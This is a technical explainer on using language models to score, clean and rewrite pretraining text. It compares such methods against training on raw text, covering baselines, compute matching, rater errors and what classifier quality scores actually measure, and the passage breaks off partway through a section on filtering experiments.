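# Refining pretraining text with language models: scoring, cleaning and rewriting, and whether it beats training on the raw text

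## What is being compared, and what would count as a fair test?

A language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining is the long first stage of building one. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of general text. Refinement means using a language model to select, clean or rewrite that text before training on it. This is appealing because web text is messy and training is expensive, but refinement uses extra compute and usually discards text, so it is not guaranteed to beat training on the original text.

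Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, in which software collects and stores pages from the public internet. The usual public source is Common Crawl. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put its size at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. Developers first apply simple hand-written rules, called rule-based filters, which might drop documents with fewer than five words or delete lines that start with "sign-in". These rules are fast but crude. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the rules behind an older collection called C4. The rule that keeps only lines ending in punctuation improved results on one benchmark more than any other single rule, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The remaining rules together did better and removed only about 7%.

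Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Penedo and colleagues cut each document into overlapping five-word runs and compute 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. If the documents share a fraction s of their runs, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% at s = 0.75 and 5% at s = 0.5. Most corpora have been through steps like these before a model refines them, so "raw text" means the corpus before the refinement under test, even if rules have already cleaned it.

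Continued pretraining is further next-token training of a finished model, usually on text from one field or language. Plain continued pretraining uses that text without the refinement under test.

Researchers judge the result by validation loss and by benchmark scores. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text held out of training. It is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), the best model trained on a small sample of unfiltered Common Crawl reached 3.37, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 1 in 29. The held-out text has to be the same for every model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data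 Matches Target Tasks* (2025) points out that loss on the training text cannot rank datasets, because easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or problems with known answers, and the score is usually the share the model gets right.

### One page, three operations

Suppose a crawl brings back this page (the line numbers are for reference):

```
0  Home | Recipes | Shop | Sign in
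1  How to descale a kettle
2  Fill the kettle halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar.
3  Bring it to the boil, then leave it for 20 minutes.
4  Pour it away and rinse twice!!!!!!
5  SHARE THIS >> Tweet >> Pin
6  You may also like: 10 mugs under $10
```

The simplest operation is to score the page and keep or drop it. A quality rater, a model that scores each document, might give the page 3 on a scale from 0 to 5. A cut-off of 3 would keep the whole page in the training set, including the menu and the adverts for mugs, while a cut-off of 4 would drop all of it, including the text about vinegar.

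In program-based cleaning, the model writes commands for editing a page, and ordinary software carries them out. *Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProX, a system of this kind whose commands can delete a document, delete a range of lines or replace one string with another. Here the commands would delete line 0 and lines 5 to 6, replace the six exclamation marks with a full stop, and leave the rest of the text unchanged.

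In rewriting, a model produces a new version of the page. One prompt tested in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) begins "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ". The output might run: "How do I remove limescale from a kettle? Fill it halfway with equal parts water and white vinegar, boil it and wait 20 minutes. The acid dissolves the mineral deposits. Empty the kettle and rinse it twice." The sentence about acid is true, but it was not on the page. The rewriting model added it, so a gain from training on rewritten text may come partly from that model's existing knowledge.

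Scoring removes text, and program-based cleaning mostly does too, but rewriting can multiply it. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida (2026) rewrote 10-billion-token subsets of Portuguese text in four styles and got about 40 billion tokens from each subset. A fair comparison has to account for this difference in the amount of text.

### Better than what?

Papers on continued pretraining report gains over three different baselines: the base model before any extra training, the same model after plain continued pretraining, and models trained on text refined by another method. The reported gain can vary greatly depending on the baseline.

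Zhou and colleagues used OpenWebMath, a corpus of 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and averaged scores over nine mathematics benchmarks. Their abstract reports a gain of 20.3 points for Code Llama, a 7-billion-parameter model. That is the difference between the base model, which scored 29.1, and the model trained on refined text, which scored 49.4. Continued pretraining on the unrefined corpus raised the score to 43.2, so 14.1 of the 20.3 points came from training on mathematical text and the other 6.2 came from refining it.

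Comparing a method only with other refinements can also mislead. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, scored 14.7 before the extra training. After continued pretraining, it scored 21.5 with the raw text, 25.7 with the ProX version and 18.4 with a version cleaned by hand-written rules. ProX beat the rules by 7.3 points but the raw text by only 4.2, because the rules made the results worse. A method can therefore beat every other refinement and still do worse than the raw text. Showing that refinement helps requires a comparison with an identical model trained on the raw text, whether through continued pretraining or from scratch.

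### Three ways to equalise a test

Even with the right baseline, experimenters must decide what to keep equal between the two training runs. In the TinyLlama experiment, the raw corpus held 15 billion tokens, and ProX kept about 5 billion. Both models trained on 15 billion tokens, so the raw run went through its text once and the refined run went through its text three times, or three epochs. The two runs therefore used the same number of training tokens but very different numbers of unique tokens, which are the tokens in the training set not counting repeats.

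| Held equal | Plain run | Refined run | What a win for refinement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 15 billion unique, one epoch | 5 billion unique, three epochs | Refined text makes better use of a training run of this length, repetition included |
| Unique tokens | 5 billion drawn at random from the raw text, three epochs | 5 billion unique, three epochs | Refined text is better token for token |
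| Total compute | About 17 billion training tokens | 15 billion training tokens, plus the cost of refining | Refining was a better use of the compute than more training |

**Equal training tokens** is the common basis for comparison. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D arithmetic operations (FLOPs), for N parameters and D training tokens, so two models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens use the same compute. Some papers call this "compute-matched". *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), for example, caps training at 200 billion tokens, which its baseline reaches by repeating 10 billion tokens of original text 20 times. When the models differ in size, equal tokens no longer means equal compute, and *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) compares models both at equal tokens and at equal compute.

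The refined run repeats its text, which can put it at a disadvantage. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of repeated text relative to fresh text. For a run with U unique tokens and D training tokens, it finds the amount of fresh text, U_eq, that gives the same loss in a single epoch. The value of a repeated token is then (U_eq − U) / (D − U), which is 1 if repeats are as good as fresh text and 0 if they are worthless. For a second epoch, the value was 0.87 to 1.02. For runs of up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeat fell to one half at about four to five epochs. TinyLlama's run had about 14 tokens per parameter and three epochs, so its disadvantage was probably modest. This is an extrapolation, because Chai and Xiong trained small models from scratch and did not study continued pretraining.

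Using identical training settings for both runs can also make the comparison unfair. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained a 12.6-billion-parameter model for ten epochs on heavily filtered text. Its benchmark score rose from 0.489 to 0.523 when they doubled weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and limits the damage from repetition. The same change slightly hurt a model that saw its text only once. Giving both runs the settings best suited to one epoch therefore favours the raw text.

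Comparing corpora at **equal unique tokens** removes the handicap of repetition, but it leaves out the 10 billion tokens that refinement discarded. Nobody with 15 billion tokens would train on a random third of them, so this test isolates the quality of the text but does not settle which corpus to use. The count is also imprecise. Fang and colleagues found many exact and near duplicates in DCLM-baseline, a widely used filtered corpus, and all of them count as unique tokens unless someone deduplicates again. Four rewrites of one page also count as four pages of unique tokens, although they may contain the same facts.

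A comparison at **equal total compute** counts the compute used for refinement as well as for training. Zhou and colleagues estimate that refining 60 billion raw tokens with a 0.3-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. If compute scales with the amount of text, refining 15 billion tokens would take roughly 1.25 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about an eighth of the 10²⁰ that TinyLlama's continued pretraining needed. The run on raw text should then get nearly 2 billion extra training tokens. This adjustment is small when the cleaning model is small, but rewriting can take far more compute. The configurations that Niklaus and colleagues tried ranged from 8 GPU-days to over 15 GPU-months.

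Which compute to count as part of refining is debatable. Zhou and colleagues leave out the 5.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs used to pretrain the base of their cleaning model, arguing that any existing pretrained model could serve. That seems reasonable for a team that already has one. The compute used to refine a corpus can also be divided among all the training runs that use it, so it adds less to each run when many teams reuse the corpus.

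### Why a fair comparison can still mislead

Two training runs with the same settings and text end with different scores because their random starting parameters and document order differ. Scores also vary within a run. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of one 1-billion-parameter model. Researchers can address this variation by repeating runs, but many cannot afford to. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, reports one run per configuration and cites other recent work that does the same because of cost.

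Variation between training runs matters more when the difference being measured is small. Niklaus and colleagues did 72 training runs to check their main result and found that scores varied by 0.16 to 0.49 points between runs. Mixing in rewritten text raised scores by around 5 points, far more than that variation could explain. But their FAQ and tutorial formats scored 14.45 and 14.30 in single runs, a difference too small to favor either one.

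Tests on small models can also mislead, and more runs do not fix this. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM did better at one learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment) and worse at a slightly higher one, with three runs for each result. In Almeida's Portuguese experiments, rewriting good source text gained 3.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, but at 1.1 billion parameters, unrewritten poorer text did about as well as the rewritten good text. Mohri and colleagues found that most of their filters beat unfiltered text for a 15-million-parameter model however long it trained, but from 330 million parameters upwards, unfiltered text eventually did better.

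Results probably do carry over a modest gap in scale. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) used smaller models to choose training text for a 760-million-parameter model, and the benefit held until the smaller model's training compute fell to about a quarter of the larger model's. The gap between a 1-billion-parameter model and a leading commercial model is far larger.

Finally, refined text can resemble the benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tests an extreme case by selecting web pages for their similarity to the training questions of ten standard benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pages averaged 66.5 on those ten, against 64.8 for one trained on pages that a standard quality classifier had picked. On 39 other benchmarks it scored lower, 44.2 against 46.3. Rewriting can produce the same effect through format alone. One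 of the prompts from Niklaus and colleagues turns a page into a table followed by a question and answer. Compared with ordinary filtered web text, it raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test made of questions and answers, by 18.7 points and lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. Validation loss has the same problem, since someone has to choose the held-out text. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss over three collections, made up of general web pages, educational pages and machine-written text, and checked that the trends were the same on each.

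## How does a language model score documents for quality?

A large language model can judge whether a web page is worth training on, but a pretraining corpus holds billions of pages, so judging them all is expensive. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that picks out text for primary-school children, estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million. That estimate uses the prices of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. Most scoring systems therefore work in two stages. A large model, the judge, labels a sample of documents, and a much smaller model, the quality rater, learns to reproduce those labels and then scores the whole corpus.

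### From pairwise judgements to a score

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which many later papers use as a point of comparison, rates texts on four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. The judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, reads two texts and answers one question about them, such as which has more educational value. The prompt for that criterion mentions clear explanations, step-by-step reasoning, and questions with answers.

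They used pairs because the judge seemed better at comparing texts than at scoring them one at a time. In a small test, the team ranked ten documents by writing style and measured how closely the judge's ranking matched theirs, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.79 when the judge compared pairs and 0.61 when it gave each document a score out of ten. This is weak evidence because the test covered only ten documents and one criterion, and some later systems went back to individual scores.

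For each criterion, the judge compared 250,000 pairs of extracts, each at most 512 tokens long. Models tend to favour a text because of its position in the prompt, so the team presented each pair in both orders, collected several answers for each order and averaged them. The average gives the probability that the judge picks one extract over the other, for example 0.88 for A over B.

The Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them two at a time, connects these probabilities to a score s for each text:

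P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

The rater is Sheared-Llama, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, with four extra outputs, one per criterion. During training it scores the two texts of a pair separately. The sigmoid of the difference between the scores gives the rater's own probability, q, and the training algorithm adjusts the rater to reduce −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), where p is the judge's probability. After training, the rater can score documents one at a time, which makes it practical for a large corpus. On pairs held out of training, it agreed with the judge more than 93% of the time.

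Wettig and colleagues then scored 260 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a deduplicated mixture of web pages, books, code and reference works. They split long documents into segments of up to 512 tokens and averaged the segments' scores, weighted by length. The scoring took 520 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, compared with about 200 hours for each of their training runs.

### Sampling against taking the top

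After scoring the documents, Wettig and colleagues draw them at random with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), rather than keeping only those with the highest scores. The temperature τ sets how strongly the score affects the draw.

Suppose three documents have scores of 2, 0 and −1. At a temperature of τ = 1, their weights are e² = 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e⁻¹ = 0.37. Dividing by the total of 8.76 gives shares of about 84%, 11% and 4%. At τ = 2, the weights are 2.72, 1 and 0.61, and the shares become 63%, 23% and 14%. As τ approaches zero, the best document's share approaches 100%, which amounts to keeping only the top scorer. At a very high temperature, each document has close to a one-in-three chance. These chances apply to the first draw. Each document can enter the training set only once, so the shares are recalculated over the remaining documents after each draw.

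This selection is equivalent to adding a random number from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, multiplied by τ, to each document's score and keeping the documents with the highest totals. Wettig and colleagues scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1. At τ = 2, the random part has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so chance affects the ranking much more than quality does. The selected text leans towards high scores but still resembles the whole corpus.

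To test the two approaches, the team trained 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 30 billion tokens, about 12% of the scored corpus. Every run used the same proportions of web pages, books, code and other sources. A model trained on randomly chosen text averaged 44.9 over ten benchmarks.

| Criterion | Highest scores only | Sampled at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
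| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |

For every criterion, sampling documents did at least as well as keeping only the highest-scoring ones. The two methods tied on educational value, but their results differed by task. Keeping only the highest scores raised reading comprehension by 3.8 points but slightly lowered common sense and world knowledge, while sampling improved all ten benchmarks. Keeping only the documents that scored highest on required expertise lowered common sense by 6.3 points. Sampling also gave lower perplexity on held-out text, which is e raised to the power of the validation loss. Perplexity was 8.96 for random text, 8.91 for text sampled by educational value and 10.59 for the highest-scoring text. Keeping only the top documents probably does worse because they cover too little of what people write about.

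The sampled model did about as well as one that scored 46.8 after training on 50% more randomly selected text. Training on less text saves roughly 100 H100 hours per run, but producing the quality scores took 520 hours, so scoring reduces total compute only after about five runs of this size.

### Marks instead of comparisons

Several systems ask the judge about one document at a time. The simplest is Ask-LLM, from *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2024). Sachdeva and colleagues show the judge a document and ask whether it contains an "informative signal" for pretraining a language model. Their prompt defines good text as well formatted, containing some usable knowledge of the world, and free of harmful content. The score is the probability that the judge assigns to answering "yes", so a document at 0.95 ranks above one at 0.6, although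 the judge would probably answer yes to both. They also tried asking for numerical scores, but found that these were noisy for borderline documents unless the prompt included detailed grading rules.

Ask-LLM has no second stage, so its language model must read every document. The method behind FineWeb-Edu, a dataset that Penedo and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this. Llama-3-70B scores pages for educational quality from 0 to 5, and a small classifier learns to predict the scores, according to *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026). *DAiSy* (2026), a study of selecting text during training, reports that the dataset keeps pages with a score of at least 3. FineWeb-Edu contains about 1.3 trillion tokens.

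Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to 14 ratings in *DataMan*. To choose them, they took the documents that a language model predicted best and worst and asked GPT-4 to explain why. They condensed the explanations into 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence and originality, and added an overall score. GPT-4 then marked 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on every criterion, which cost $13,858. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these marks and used it to rate 447 billion tokens of text.

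Peng and colleagues give two reasons for marking documents individually instead of comparing them in pairs. The first is that comparing N documents with each other takes N(N − 1) judgements, though this doesn't really apply to QuRating, which judged a sample of pairs and let the rater generalise. The second is more persuasive. They looked at the top three documents in QuRating's writing-style test and thought even people would struggle to rank them. If all three are good enough to train on, their order hardly matters. The Bradley-Terry model can represent a near-tie as a preference close to 0.5, but selecting from the top of the list still separates documents on tiny differences in score.

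*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of model calls needed for pairwise judging. It reads the judge's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" directly, instead of asking repeatedly and averaging the answers. In a test on 500 samples, the two methods' results differed by less than 0.03 on average, and the new method needed a twentieth of the calls.

### Combining scores

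*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses small training runs to set how much each of a document's quality scores should count. It uses 25 scores for each document in SlimPajama. Eleven come from trained raters, including QuRating's four and the FineWeb-Edu rater. The rest are simple statistics, such as word counts, and measures of similarity to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

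Zhuang and colleagues start with a random set of 25 weights, select the documents with the highest weighted total, train an 18-million-parameter model on them and record its validation loss. After doing this 256 times, they fit a regression model that predicts the loss from the weights. They use it to search far more weightings without training more models, and average the best ones. Educational value received the largest weight, 5.6%, and writing style received almost none.

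A 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 47.0 on benchmarks with the learned weights, but only 44.7 with a plain average of all 25 scores. The plain average did worse than QuRating's educational score alone, which gave 46.2.

*FIRE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines QuRating's four scores without small training runs. It sorts the corpus by each score, cuts it into slices and uses GPT-4o to estimate how often a document from each slice beats a randomly chosen one. These win rates put all four scores on a common scale. The combined score gives less weight to any of the four that largely duplicates the others.

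### Doing without a trained rater

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) uses a large judge but no small rater. It converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar documents into clusters, and merges these into larger clusters to form a tree. Starting from the top, the judge marks 100 random documents in a cluster. The algorithm keeps the whole cluster if the average mark is high enough and discards it if the average is low enough. Otherwise, it repeats the test on the smaller clusters inside, so the judge marks most of its documents in the parts of the tree where good and bad ones are mixed.

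Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that this needs at most 2Kn judgements, where K is the number of clusters in the final division and n is the number of documents sampled from each. They also prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the average quality of the kept text falls below the chosen cut-off by at most √(log(1.3K/δ)/n), on a scale from 0 to 1. This guarantee is very loose at the settings they used. With n = 100, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it allows a shortfall of 0.32, which is more than the whole cut-off of 0.2 for keeping a cluster under the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments, in which the algorithm used less cautious estimates. The judge read less than 10% of the text, but that can still be a very large number of documents, because FineWeb, the largest corpus they tested, has 5.85 billion.

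Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, dispense with the judge as well. They take 90 public language models, whose benchmark results are known, and measure each model's loss on text from about 10,000 websites. If the models that do well on a benchmark also tend to predict a site's text well, the site gets a high score. More exactly, the score for site j adds up, over all pairs of models k and l,

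sign(error_k − error_l) × (rank_j(k) − rank_j(l))

where error is the model's error rate on the benchmark and rank_j is its position when the models are ordered by loss on site j, from lowest to highest. Suppose one model gets 30% of the questions wrong and another gets 50% wrong. If the weaker model also has the higher loss on a site, the pair raises that site's score, and if it has the lower loss, the pair reduces it.

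Thrush and colleagues take sites from the top of the list until they have enough text. They then train a fast word-based classifier to tell the chosen sites from the rest, which lets them score individual pages, including pages from sites they never measured. Researchers using this method have to choose a benchmark but don't have to define quality.

### Gains when training from scratch

The main results below all come from models trained from scratch. The studies used different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

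| Study | Model and training tokens | Baseline | With scored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wettig and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters, 30 billion tokens | Random text: 44.9 | Educational value, sampled: 46.7 |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | 0.8 billion, 524 billion | Whole corpus: 40.7 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | Ask-LLM's top 10%: 44.2 |
| Thrush and colleagues | 0.16 billion, 3.2 billion | Random text: average rank 3.75 among seven methods | Perplexity correlations: average rank 1.75 |
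| Peng and colleagues | 1.3 billion, 30 billion | Random text: 44.9 | Overall score of 5: 49.1 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 1.3 billion, 30 billion | Random text: 43.8 | FineWeb-Edu rater: 45.8; Meta-rater: 47.0 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | 7.2 billion, 150 billion | Random text: 52.1 | Meta-rater: 55.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.3 billion, 20 billion | Random text: 47.5 | Best single QuRating score: 48.1; FIRE: 50.0 |
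| Busa-Fekete and colleagues | 4 billion, 172 billion | Unfiltered FineWeb: 48.8 | FineWeb-Edu rater: 50.2; tree-based: 50.8 |

The early results were encouraging but came from unusual or very small set-ups. Sachdeva and colleagues trained T5 models, an older design that reads text with one network and writes with another. Training on the best 10% of the corpus gave better results than training on all of it. This is impressive because the 10% run repeated its 18 billion tokens about 29 times, while the full-corpus run repeated its text fewer than three times. When a mid-sized model selected the text, the trained model matched full-data training with 44% less training, but scoring the corpus took 42% as much compute as a full training run. The first run therefore saves about 2%, and only later runs that reuse the scores save more.

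DataMan's gain of 4.2 points over random text is the largest in the table, but it also needs the most scrutiny. DataMan's benchmark scores for random text and for QuRating match those in the QuRating paper to the last digit, although DataMan selected from a larger pool and its perplexities are different. Peng and colleagues probably copied the scores instead of retraining those models. If so, the 4.2 points include any difference between the two teams' training and testing. A comparison within DataMan avoids this problem. Models trained on documents with overall scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 averaged 38.4, 43.4, 44.6, 47.9 and 49.1. The ratings clearly separate bad text from good, but the size of the gain over random text remains uncertain.

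Two of the 2025 papers retested QuRating's four scores and got different results. Zhuang and colleagues found that text selected by any of the four beat random text, by 1.5 to 2.4 points. Xu and colleagues found gains of 0 to 0.6 points, and their version of Ask-LLM gained only 0.1. Gains that small are close to the variation Niklaus and colleagues measured between identical runs. Both teams used 1.3-billion-parameter models and SlimPajama, so the results probably differ because of how the teams selected text. Xu and colleagues kept the top 3% of the corpus. Zhuang and colleagues kept about 5% and also fixed the share of each source, so that a high cut-off could not exclude whole kinds of text. This explanation is only a guess, because the teams also used different benchmarks and amounts of training, but it fits the earlier finding that keeping only the highest-scoring text reduces variety.

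It also helps explain how later methods can select top-scoring documents and still do well. When DataMan selects by an individual criterion, it keeps the original mix of sources. Its overall score has only five levels, and most documents get a 4 or a 5, so choosing randomly among the 5s still leaves plenty of variety.

Zhuang and colleagues also calculated that producing all the trained raters' scores took 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 1.4 times as much as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. With the same total compute, a model could have trained on about 73 billion tokens of random text. A model trained on 60 billion random tokens scored 45.7, so one trained on 73 billion would probably still have scored slightly below Meta-rater's 47.0. The FineWeb-Edu rater, which needed the least compute, added only 2% to the compute of the training run, and the resulting model slightly outscored the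 one trained on twice as much random text. For a team planning a single small run, that is a much better use of compute than producing 25 scores.

The effect of model size is less clear. Meta-rater's gain was 3.2 points at 1.3 billion parameters, 1.7 at 3.3 billion and 3.1 at 7.2 billion, with no steady trend. In *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), the FineWeb-Edu rater's gain over raw FineWeb shrank from 1.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the two models differed in more than size. In the same tests, the DCLM classifier did better, gaining 2.0% for the smaller model and 1.5% for the larger. It uses no language-model judge and favours pages that resemble a trusted set of questions,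 answers and explanations.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages, keeping the top 10% of documents. The two classifiers performed about equally well. Selecting text with a version of the FineWeb-Edu rater trained only on English still clearly beat using unselected text.

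How much a scoring method helps also depends on the text it starts from. Thrush and colleagues tested theirs in larger experiments whose plan they had published in advance. On raw web text, it beat the DCLM classifier on an average of 22 benchmarks, and its advantage grew with model size up to the largest model they trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters. On text that had already been through DCLM's other cleaning and filtering steps, it brought no benefit. The site scores were an early sign of this. They ranged from −0.07 to 0.32 in the raw pool but only from 0.23 to 0.33 in the cleaned one, so they gave little basis for choosing one site over another.

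Filtering text a second time can sometimes help. Garrod and colleagues scored 322 million documents from FineWeb-Edu, an already filtered dataset, and models trained with their selection had a higher average score on nine benchmarks than models trained with ordinary FineWeb-Edu. They ran each configuration once, and a few tasks account for most of the gain.

An average can hide losses on individual tasks. In the FineWeb experiment by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the FineWeb-Edu rater raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on ARC, the school science test, from 37.9 to 48.5, but lowered its score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday common sense, from 71.1 to 68.6. Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with their version of Ask-LLM, which raised the score on the easier half of ARC by 4.4 points and lowered the HellaSwag score by 3.2.

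### What a small rater loses

Training a small rater to copy a judge's decisions introduces errors, and the published accuracy figures understate them. Edu-QuRating's best rater picks the same text as its judge in 91.7% of pairs, and DataMan's gives the same mark as its judge about 80% of the time. These figures measure only agreement with the judge, which also makes mistakes. The two figures also can't be compared directly, because random guessing would match the judge half the time on a pair but only a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

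The rater's errors matter more when its scores are used to select documents. Suppose the judge would accept 10 of every 100 documents and reject the other 90, and the rater agrees with the judge on 90% of each group. The rater then passes 9 of the 10 good documents and 9 of the 90 others, so the judge would have rejected half of the selected documents. In practice the damage is probably smaller, because a rater tends to make mistakes on borderline documents. Random errors do more harm. When *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) flipped some of a filter's labels at random, the filter became substantially worse. That experiment was about removing unwanted abilities from a model, so it supports the general point but is only weak evidence of how large the effect is in quality filtering.

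Small raters also tend to make coarser distinctions. Sachdeva and colleagues found that they accept advertising copy that larger raters reject, and that larger raters become more useful as the model being trained gets larger. *Joint Selection* found that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM scores barely distinguish one poor document from another. This would be a problem for a team that wants to remove only the worst 20% of a corpus, though it hardly matters when keeping only the best 5%.

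Garrod and colleagues cut their extracts to 512 tokens to suit the small rater, so the judge scored only part of any longer document. The judge can apply a new criterion with just a new prompt, while the rater needs new labels and more training.

These losses may matter less for the final model than for any single document. Sachdeva and colleagues compared the rankings of their two largest T5 judges and found a Kendall's tau of only 0.42, yet models trained on different judges' selections were similar in quality. They argue that a model's quality depends on the selected text as a whole, so two quite different selections can be equally good.

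The tree-based experiments come closest to testing whether a trained rater is worth having. On FineWeb, with the same FineWeb-Edu prompt, the tree beat the rater by an average of 1.8 points across eight benchmarks at 270 million parameters, 1.3 at 1 billion and 0.7 at 4 billion. But the tree used marks from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the rater had learned from the older Llama-3-70B, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. The tree is also approximate, because it treats all documents in a cluster alike. To measure only how much is lost when a small rater copies a large judge, someone would have to train two identical models, one on documents chosen by the judge and the other on documents chosen by a rater trained on that judge's marks.

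## What do quality scores measure?

Selecting text by a quality score can improve benchmark results even if the score doesn't measure anything a reader would call quality. In classifier-based filtering, the method behind the DCLM classifier, the developer picks a trusted set of good documents, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keeps the web pages with the highest scores. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (ICML 2026, first titled "The Data-Quality Illusion") that strict filtering often makes the selected text less like the trusted set, though many researchers assume that filtering helps because the selected pages resemble that set.

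### Ranking by a ratio

The classifier learns from equal numbers of trusted documents and web pages. Let pHQ(x) be the probability of drawing document x from the trusted ("high-quality") set, and pLQ(x) the probability of drawing it from the web crawl, which counts as low-quality. The best possible classifier gives x a score equal to the chance that it came from the trusted set:

s(x) = pHQ(x) / (pHQ(x) + pLQ(x))

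Dividing the top and bottom by pLQ(x) gives s = r / (r + 1), where r = pHQ(x) / pLQ(x). The score rises with r, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. A document can therefore rank highly because it is common in the trusted set or because it is rare on the web.

Suppose the web contains only four kinds of page:

| Kind of page | Share of trusted set | Share of web | Ratio r | Score |
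|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked proofs | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Step-by-step explanations | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.80 |
| Forum answers | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Product listings | 0% | 49% | 0 | 0 |

Forum answers make up half of the trusted set and proofs only a tenth, but proofs rank higher because they are 40 times rarer than forum answers on the web.

Keeping the top 51% of this web removes the product listings, which brings the selected text closer to the trusted set. Keeping only the top 11% also removes the forum answers, so half of the trusted set no longer has a counterpart in the selected text. Keeping only the top 1% leaves nothing but proofs. As the filter gets stricter, the selected text first becomes more like the trusted set and then less like it.

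Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as reweighting the trusted set. The filter keeps every web page whose ratio r is at least a cut-off τ. Since pLQ(x) = pHQ(x) / r, the result is the same as deleting trusted text with a ratio below τ and weighting the rest by 1/r. At the 11% cut-off, explanations make up 91% of the selected text, compared with 40% of the trusted set.

Importance sampling draws web pages with probability proportional to r instead of applying a cut-off. In the example, this gives forum answers a weight of 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.50, explanations 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 and proofs 0.01 × 10 = 0.10, which are their shares of the trusted set.

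### Higher benchmark scores, worse predictions

To test this on real text, the team filtered RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. Their trusted sets included OpenOrca (3 million machine-written answers to questions and instructions), KnowledgePile (1 million documents rich in factual knowledge), OpenWebMath and the 2,250 training questions of ARC-Easy, the easier half of the school science test. For each trusted set, the team trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of the corpus, always keeping enough text to train without repeating any.

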